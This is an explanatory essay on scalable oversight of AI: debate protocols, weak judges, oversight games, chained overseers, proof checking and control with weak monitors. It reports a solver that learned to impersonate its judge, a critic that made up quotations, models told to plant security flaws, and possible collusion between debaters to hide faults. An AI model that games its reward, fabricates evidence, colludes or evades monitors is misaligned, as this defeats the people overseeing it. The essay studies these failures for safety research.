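Debate is a proposed way for a judge to decide which of two stronger agents is right when they disagree. Each agent earns a reward for exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to recognise a fault once the rival has pointed it out, instead of finding it alone.

### Finding a fault and confirming one

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is a prime number. A judge might need dozens of divisions to discover that she is wrong, but if Bob replies that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the judge can check this with a single multiplication.

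Other faults are nearly as hard to confirm as to find. If Bob objects that a legal brief misreads an old case, the judge may need a lot of legal training to tell whether he is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. A rival rewarded for winning will also make up objections when it can't find a real one.

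Let s be the chance that the rival sees a fault that is there, c the chance that the judge accepts a valid objection, and b the chance that the judge accepts a bogus one. If the rival always objects to something, the judge flags faulty work with probability sc + (1 − s)b and sound work with probability b. The difference is s(c − b), so the deterrence condition becomes

s(c − b)F ≥ g.

The penalty needed no longer depends on the judge's own ability to find faults. If a rival sees 60% of faults, and the judge accepts 90% of valid objections and 20% of bogus ones, a penalty of about 2.4 times the gain is enough. A judge working alone who finds one fault in twenty would need a penalty of 20 times the gain. But no penalty works if the rival sees no faults (s = 0) or if the judge can't tell valid objections from bogus ones (c = b).

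### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original version, a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

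"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February, because each agent uses its turn to make the point most likely to win. An agent that switches to a new line of argument, such as suggesting Hawaii instead, concedes the old one. A short debate can therefore represent a very large number of possible arguments, just as a novice at the board game Go can learn which of two professionals is probably better by watching them play and counting the score.

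### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

The same idea lets a judge deal with a calculation far too long to check. Suppose Alice adds up a ledger with 1,024 entries but adds entry 700 incorrectly. Bob adds up the ledger too and gets a different total. The judge has time to check only one addition.

In each round, Alice states the balance at the midpoint of the stretch in dispute. If Bob agrees with it, the error is in the second half, and if he disagrees, it is in the first. Alice first gives the balance after entry 512. Bob agrees, which leaves entries 513 to 1,024. He disagrees with her balance after entry 768, which leaves 513 to 768. They keep halving the stretch this way, and after ten rounds only entry 700 remains. The agents agree on the balance before it and disagree on the balance after it, so the judge does that one addition and Alice loses.

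Alice can't escape by lying about a midpoint, since this only moves the first error to an earlier entry. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the ledger, so a ledger with about a million entries needs only twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues note that the method works only for calculations that give the same result every time.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves a general result about which questions a weaker judge can settle. A judge working alone can answer questions that take a manageable amount of work, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as what the factors of 8,051 are. With two debaters and a manageable number of turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve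 with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is counting the primes below an enormous number.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and it replaces the human judge with a procedure that suits the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to match it. In their one experiment, a modest one, agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only six of them, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, so the classifier had more protection than most judges have.

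### Flaws that neither side can locate

Bob could find the false entry because he could work out every balance himself. In other cases he might know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing where her argument fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both of them that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of those claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he challenges a range that contains no factor, Alice divides it again, and the debate ends with a true statement,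 so Alice wins.

Bob might still win this debate by explaining the fast test to the judge. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation also arose without prompting in experiments that Beth Barnes published in 2020. In such a debate, Bob tells the judge that a long argument contains a flaw but can't find it, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

In the ledger example, if Bob had to guess at each step which half contained the error, he would reach entry 700 only once in 1,024 debates, and deterring Alice would take a penalty of more than 1,000 times her gain. An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to judge, but this gives up the shortcut that made debate attractive.

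### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead make Bob's task easier. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and no longer has to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and a human judges the last one. At each stage, Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

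Suppose that one of the 1,024 entries is false and neither agent can tell which. Bob gives each half of the ledger a 50% chance of containing the error, each quarter a 25% chance, and so on. After ten rounds they reach a single entry, which Bob thinks is false with probability 1/1,024. If Alice says he is too doubtful, she is nearly always right but gains only 1/1,024 of a point. In one debate out of 1,024, on average, the entry is false and she loses almost a whole point. Her expected gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from both of them no longer gives her an advantage.

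The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can secure an average score of at least

1/ρ^(d + 1),

where d is the number of times the argument divides and ρ measures how fragile it is. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that holds her average score to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d + 1) + η,

where η is a margin that he can shrink by computing more. When Alice always gives false answers, only the margin is left.

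The condition on ρ is the most restrictive. It requires that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose that 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance that the conclusion changes. But in a proof with 300 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could make it nearly certain that the proof fails.

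As with the proof, when Alice divides the ledger in half, a small doubt about each half can become twice as large a doubt about the whole, so ρ is 2. With ten divisions, an honest Alice is sure of only 1/2,048 of a point. Bob's margin would have to be smaller still, and because his work grows with 1/η², checking all 1,024 entries would take far less work. His work also grows steeply with the number of subclaims in each division, by a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

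A true argument that is too fragile loses under this protocol, just as a false one does. Rejecting true arguments is safer than accepting false ones, but the protocol may reject much good work. Barnes makes this objection in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the method for a general audience. She admires the mathematics but argues that it doesn't solve her original examples, because the problem was always to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. She also doubts that everything a model knows has a short and robust justification, and mentions translation learned without matched texts as a likely exception.

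The theorem also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim in an honest argument, and that the human is right about the last one. In the same discussion, Irving adds that the debaters must be similar. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, or a very different kind of model, she can make arguments that he can't defend against. Debate can therefore work when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not when one debater is much weaker than the other, so a single strong agent among weaker peers would have no suitable opponent.

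The main theorem also contained an error, which came from the way the first version defined stability. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

It is also unclear whether training would lead models to behave as the theorem predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's score stayed near or below zero, and the prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation, and it would be a weak one, since the models were too poor at the task to obfuscate anything. But it shows that an equilibrium can exist without training reaching it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists things that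 debate still needs, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The early successes came from tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Akbir Khan and co-authors used questions about short stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after reading a debate, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). At that accuracy, if the principal penalised whichever debater the judge rejected, a penalty of about 1.3 times the gain from lying would be enough to deter it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had found in a similar setting that more skilful debaters made judges more accurate, whereas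 a more skilful adviser with no opponent made them less accurate.

Hiding a text from the judge is a poor way to simulate a gap in competence, though. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read the story, and a judge with ordinary reading skills can understand a passage once somebody quotes it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and co-authors also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic. They found that on tasks with no hidden text, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question directly.

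*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* helps explain these mixed results. Its experiments used programming problems and visual puzzles that the judge could see in full. One strong model proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two.

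The debater was better than the judge at solving problems in all five pairings, so that advantage can't explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't. Success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the condition s(c − b)F ≥ g. Letting the agents rebut each other had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit with less work.

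People seem to gain from debate even without a hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

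That is an improvement, but 57.6% is not far above chance. A principal who relied on one such verdict would need a penalty of about 6.6 times the gain. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, reached 65.3%.

AI judges had mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) was more favourable to AI judges. Those playing the part of particular people reached 78.5% after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges, and every type of judge did better with debate than with a single adviser.

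Rhetoric can also sway people. Liu and colleagues had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, without changing the evidence. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. It also included only debates in which the trick had moved at least one AI judge, so an average trick may have a smaller effect. But training a debater would also select for successful tricks.

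### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge but did not train the debaters on the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both a solver, which wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued against them. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

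Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling even as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver kept its gains:

| How the solver trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
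| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so a weaker judge did help to train a stronger solver. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training, so avoiding collapse matters more than gaining two percentage points of peak accuracy.

This success depended on restraining the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic learned to make up quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading problems, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply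 offset much of the damage.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately with an answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. Finding a fault and persuading a weaker judge of it are evidently different skills, and a more capable critic may not have both.

### Resolving disagreements instead of arguing them

If weak judges are easy to mislead, perhaps strong agents should resolve their disagreements themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two consultants with different answers read each other's arguments and look for the premise or step on which they disagree (the crux). After each turn, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.

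Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. The average results with two weak judges were:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant, with no judge | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two consultants' answers. Resolving disagreements was much better, but the judge had little to do with it. In their theory, accuracy is roughly

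P(consultants agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × P(judge picks the right one),

which assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer the consultants agree on. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, did so in 605 of 607 cases. The consultants reached agreement at least 96% of the time, so most of the errors must have been what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, where the consultant with the right answer gave it up.

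A principal who knew which consultant was better could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion. The method also depends on the consultants being honest, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models. But a debater has a reason to expose a dishonest opponent, while a consultant who persuades its partner of a false answer faces almost no further check. With stronger judges, debate beat collaboration by about three percentage points, so collaboration seems most useful when the judge can contribute least.

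### When the rival says nothing

Jiang and colleagues left out questions on which both consultants started with the wrong answer. Debate doesn't help with such questions either, because if neither strong agent sees the fault, s is zero and the judge hears nothing or an objection to something else. Many experiments pit a model against a copy of itself, as Carro's and Kenton's teams did, and copies tend to share blind spots. Unrelated models may not share them, but Irving's condition still requires the models to be about equally capable. The ideal rival would therefore be as strong as the agent it criticises and have different blind spots.

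A rival might also see the fault and keep quiet. Opposed rewards discourage this, since any points the first agent gains come from the rival. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. However, opposed rewards protect the judge only if the agents care only about the score. If both agents wanted a security hole to remain in some code, they might collude, with one accepting a lost debate to keep it there. Collusion no longer requires a loss if both debaters can win, as the format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* allows, because the critic can then agree with a wrong answer and share the reward.

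A rival's silence can leave the judge worse off than having no debate. Suppose that 10% of all work is faulty, and that a rival notices 60% of faults and objects only when it notices one. If it raises no objection, the chance of a fault falls to about 4%, and the judge can reasonably check less carefully. But if neither agent can see a certain type of fault, the rival will be silent whether or not the work contains it. The chance of that fault is therefore the same as before the debate, and the judge is now less likely to look for it.

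## How fast detection falls as the gap in ability grows

Advocates of debate expect a weak judge to be able to oversee much stronger agents, because confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. Sceptics expect the probability of detection to fall towards zero as the gap in ability grows. Each side could be right about different tasks, so the useful evidence is how quickly detection falls on each kind of task.

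### Separate ratings for guards and opponents

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play oversight games against one another. Each model played both guard and opponent, and received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. A guard rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a guard wins half its games against an equal and 9.1% against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

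They then compared these ratings with general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They modelled the relationship as three straight line segments. Below a certain level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and a little more ability makes no difference. In the middle range, its rating in the game rises in proportion to general ability. Above a higher level, the rating stops rising because the model already plays as well as anyone can. They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding at most four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The ratings roughly followed the three segments, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy.

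The flat top helps weak monitors. Once a monitor has mastered a task that has a ceiling, it loses nothing when the agent becomes more capable, just as a careful child can hold a genius to a draw at noughts and crosses. Below the ceiling, the result depends on whether general ability does more for guards or for opponents, and this varied a good deal among the four main games:

| Game | Guards, as general ability rises | Opponents, as general ability rises | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
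| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate: a judge picks the true side | Improve | Hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia: five villagers look for one secret enemy | Improve faster than opponents | Improve | 13.5% |
| Code: a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw | Hardly improve | Improve quickly | 10.0% |
| Escape: a monitor tries to contain an AI in a story | Improve | Hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in Debate, whereas random players almost never win the others. If the judge were right 51.7% of the time and the principal penalised whichever debater lost, the penalty would have to be about 29 times the gain from dishonesty to deter it.

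The low figures for the other games don't all show detection falling as opponents improve. In the escape game, opponents' ratings barely differed, so a weak guard did badly mainly because it was weak, and would have done almost as badly against an opponent of its own level. In the code game, stronger opponents won more often only because more of their altered programs worked. A working flaw was no more likely to get past the guard when a stronger model had written it. Engels and colleagues caution that these flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, so stronger models might be better at hiding flaws in a harder version of the game.

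The success rates at 400 points are also extrapolated from the fitted lines, because the models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points of general ability. In the code game, every program the guard saw contained an attempted flaw and the rules did not penalize false alarms, so a guard that flagged everything would have won every time. The guard's measured win rate therefore corresponds to q in the deterrence condition, without subtracting f.

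### A chain of overseers

A principal could try to cross a large gap in ability in small steps. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger. If that model passes, it becomes the overseer for the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every check has to be correct, because wrongly passing one model puts an untrustworthy overseer in charge of the rest.

Suppose that ratings for both roles rise one point for each point of general ability. Let D be the total gap, n the number of steps, and A the guard's built-in advantage, meaning how far its rating would exceed the opponent's if the two had equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

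[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No built-in advantage | 400-point advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

If the guard has no advantage, splitting the gap in two raises its chance of success at each step from 9.1% to 24%, but succeeding at both steps is less likely than succeeding once at 9.1%. If the guard has a 400-point advantage, it succeeds at each half-step 76% of the time and at both 57.7% of the time. Each further step shrinks the gap by less than the one before and adds another chance to fail.

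A chain therefore helps only when the guard already has an advantage, and even then only slightly. With an 800-point advantage, the best chain raises success from 91% to 94%. The success rates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so chaining can't raise them further.

The formula also multiplies the chances as if each check were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely. If each overseer learned what counts as a fault from the one before, a type of fault the first overseer couldn't see might pass every later check.

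### How much work a weak judge can save

A principal may only want to know how often a strong agent is right. The reliable method is to get ground-truth labels, meaning verdicts known to be correct, for a random sample of its answers. Expert labels are expensive, so developers often have another model grade a much larger sample, then use a few expert labels to correct for that model's average error. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how many labels this can save.

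Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They prove that, with randomly sampled labels, no unbiased method can make the labels go further than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as far as they would without the judge. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the agent's answers are (and at least half the time). The factor is then at most 2. A principal who would have needed 1,000 labels still needs at least 500, even if the judge grades millions of answers.

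For example, suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. The judge catches 9 of the 10 wrong answers but also flags 9 of the 90 right ones, so half of its flags are false. The judge is wrong as often as the agent whose mistakes the principal wants to count. Here ρ² is about 0.39, and the principal still needs about 610 of the 1,000 labels.

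When expertise is nested, a weak judge can even rank strong agents in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Agent A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and agent B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. A judge who grades by its own answers agrees with A on 95 questions, including 15 both got wrong, but with B on only 85. The better agent receives the lower grade because it shares fewer of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. When Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU's exam questions correctly, graded ten leading models of mid-2024, its grades put them badly out of order.

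The limit is looser when judging a task is easier than doing it. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the agent, the factor can be as high as 20. The theorem concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a weak judge catching particular faults. But it does limit how far weak judges can replace the trusted reports that spot checks depend on.

### Grading questions the judge can't answer

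Researchers disagree about how often judging an answer is easier than producing one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether judging is easier, because the judge may do well only on questions it could have answered itself. It is more informative to measure how well it judges answers to questions it gets wrong on its own.

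In Jiang and colleagues' experiment on resolving disagreements, weak judges who could answer 19.6% of the questions alone picked the right one of two separate consultants 57.0% of the time. By a rough estimate, they would have scored 59.8% if they had chosen correctly on every question they could answer and guessed at random on the rest. Their score is therefore no evidence that they could judge answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They may have had some of this ability but lost the benefit by abandoning answers they knew after reading persuasive wrong arguments.

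Mathematics looks more favourable, since the judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment helped to train a solver that outperformed it. This is what one would expect if following a solution is easier than devising it. It doesn't prove that the judge graded well on problems it couldn't solve, because imperfect rewards can sometimes bring out ability that a model already has.

The type of question seems to matter more than its difficulty. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a gap in ability mattered much more for recalled facts than for exam questions. A judge can look for a mistake in a chain of reasoning, but it can check a bare fact only by already knowing it or looking it up.

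Training can improve a judge without making it better at the underlying task. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that smaller models trained specifically to judge have outperformed leading general models that were merely told to do so. They also ask whether such judges are future-proof, since a judge trained on the answers of existing models will have to grade those of stronger ones. (Peer prediction showed the opposite trend in Qiu and colleagues' tests, where it exposed deceptive participants better as they grew larger relative to the judge.)

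### Proofs that a simple program can check

Machine-checked proof is the clearest case of a weak checker keeping up with a strong agent. People or AI systems can write a mathematical proof in the programming language Lean so that every step follows from fixed rules, and a comparatively simple program then checks each step. The checker needs no mathematical insight, and a longer or cleverer proof only adds steps to check. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees the correctness of an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow.

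In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm, which came with a Lean proof, takes less time than that once n is large enough. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, treats the hypothesis as refuted, although Fortnow had not checked the proof himself.

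Anthropic published its own refutation, also with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled on its web page as partly understood by humans. A Lean proof lets people rely on a result before anyone fully understands the argument, which no judge in the debate experiments could safely do.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass every check. Szeider (2026) did this for OpenAI's result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, without judging the proof. He found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended claim, with a slightly weaker bound that was still enough to refute the hypothesis. Checking the statement takes much less work than reading the proof, but it still requires an expert.

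Szeider also worked out that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper did not mention this. Although the theorem is true, the algorithm has no practical use. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this, because a proof checker establishes only whether the stated claim follows, and the claim was about what happens as formulas grow without limit.

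Translating work into Lean can also be laborious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step in a well-known proof that is so obvious that Fortnow left it out of his written version, but that is very complicated to formalise. AI is quickly reducing the work involved. While Fortnow was drafting the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of his examples of a result that was hard to formalise. However, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that only some of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released that month came with Lean proofs. The others had to be checked by expert readers, which also has limits. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted that others had read them.

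### When the agent is right and the checker is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physics specialists. A typical one would take a leading expert up to a day. An AI judge could make mistakes when deciding whether two formulas were equivalent, so they rewrote the problems to have numerical answers that were hard to guess. They could then grade an answer by comparing it with the specialist's.

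OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, but the graders initially marked several of those correct answers wrong. When they reviewed these answers with the specialists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions.

In this case, the gap in ability raised the false-alarm rate, f, instead of lowering the detection rate. Penalising the wrongly flagged answers in training would have taught the model to reproduce the specialists' mistakes. The specialists could see their errors once a conflicting answer prompted them to look, which supports the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one. But they specialised in those exact calculations, and a weaker judge with the same answer key would have had no reason to doubt it.

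False alarms also make up a larger share of all flags as the agent improves, even if the checker gets no worse. Suppose a grader catches every wrong answer but wrongly rejects 6% of right ones. For the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which got 27 of the 50 problems right, the grader would flag 23 wrong answers and one or two right ones. For Astra, it would flag one wrong answer and about three right ones. The deterrence condition wouldn't change, because it depends on q and f rather than on the share of flags that are false. But a principal should be much slower to penalise Astra, because about three in four flags on its answers would be wrong.

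The same effect distorts average scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the accuracy above which an imperfect judge underrates a model:

f_w / (f_w + f_r),

where f_w is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and f_r is the share of right answers that it rejects. If these are 20% and 10%, the threshold is about 67%. The judge would give a model that is right 50% of the time a score of 55%, and one that is right 95% of the time a score of only 86.5%. It flatters the weak model and penalises the strong one, so the difference between them looks smaller than it is.

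### Controlling violations with weak overseers

A principal who learns the results of an agent's actions can control how often it does harm, even with poor overseers. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have a strong agent put forward several possible actions and score them by its own preferences. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score every option as well. The penalty for an option is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system then takes the option with the highest value of

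agent's score − λ × penalty.

After each action, the principal finds out whether it caused a violation and adjusts λ, the weight on the overseers' concerns. With a target violation rate of 10% and the step size that Overman and Bayati used for coding tasks, λ rises by 0.27 after a violation and falls by 0.03 after a safe action. Nine safe actions cancel one violation, so λ rises overall when more than one action in ten causes a violation. If it rises far enough, the system always chooses the fallback. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate can't exceed the target, whatever the tasks, as long as the overseers score every other option at least slightly differently from the fallback.

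In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reviewed each solution after seeing only four other files from the project. Always using the most thorough solution led to violations on 55% of problems and solved 29% of them. With a 10% target for violations, violations fell to 9.7%, but the share of problems solved fell to 15.3%. The fallback, a minimal solution without a planted flaw, solved 12% on its own.

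The method controlled violations well, but the overseers contributed little. If the principal had ignored them and chosen at random, using the thorough solution on 17.6% of problems and the fallback on the rest, it would also have had violations on 9.7% of problems and would have solved about 15.0%. The ten overseers therefore helped solve about one more problem in 300. At the other targets, they helped solve between one and four more.

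The overseers may have helped more in a second test, on text adventure games where the violations were acts such as lying or stealing. With a 10% target, the violation rate was 10.9% and the average reward was 49, compared with 21.5% and 54 for the unconstrained agent. Drawing lots at the same violation rate would have earned about 45. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the advantage over drawing lots could be luck. A real advantage is plausible, though, because a theft in a story is usually visible in the description of the action, while the security flaws were designed to look like ordinary programming choices.

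The guarantee comes from the observed outcomes, which are a form of trusted report. In the coding test, the researchers knew which solutions had secret instructions behind them. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates delays and random noise in this information, but that result does not cover systematic blind spots. If the principal discovered only half of the violations, λ would settle where the discovered ones met the 10% target, and the true rate would be about 20%. The method also has to observe violations to learn from them, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

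### Tasks that favour the checker

A weak checker does best when the strong agent can supply evidence that makes its claim easy to confirm. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every possible group, which would take far too long. But if an agent names 300 people, a simple program can confirm the claim by checking 44,850 pairs, no matter how much more capable the agent is.

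If the agent reports that no such group exists, the monitor has no comparable list to check. Oversight often depends on claims like this, such as the claim that a program contains no hidden flaw. A weak monitor can confirm a flaw that somebody demonstrates much more easily than it can confirm that there are none. Formal proof can sometimes confirm that there are none, but only where somebody can state exactly what "no flaw" means and the agent can prove it.

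Work with visible consequences is the next easiest to check, because a principal can control the rate of failures if they come early enough and none does too much harm. Checking is hardest for work such as strategic advice or recalling obscure facts, where the monitor has no steps to work through and the outcome is late or ambiguous, so a monitor that knows less will detect less.

The principal partly chooses the agent's task and the form of its answer. Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into numbers so that grading took no expertise, and a principal can likewise ask for a proof or a runnable test along with the work. This requirement will exclude some good work that nobody can put into such a form, and the principal has to decide how much of it to give up.

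## Whether strong peers make the same mistakes or protect one another

When a task offers no evidence that a weak checker can use, the principal has to rely on strong agents to check each other. This works only if they have different blind spots and are willing to report one another.

### Weighing unequal votes

Voting is the simplest way to combine agents of unequal ability. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that everybody votes honestly and that their errors are independent. A yes vote from an agent who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each vote the weight

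log(p/(1 − p))

and chooses the side with the larger total.

An agent who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Four of the weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.62, so they can never overrule the stronger one. Eight have a combined weight of 3.24, so they can overrule the stronger agent, but only if all eight disagree with it. That happens so rarely that adding them raises the group's accuracy from 95% to just 95.02%.

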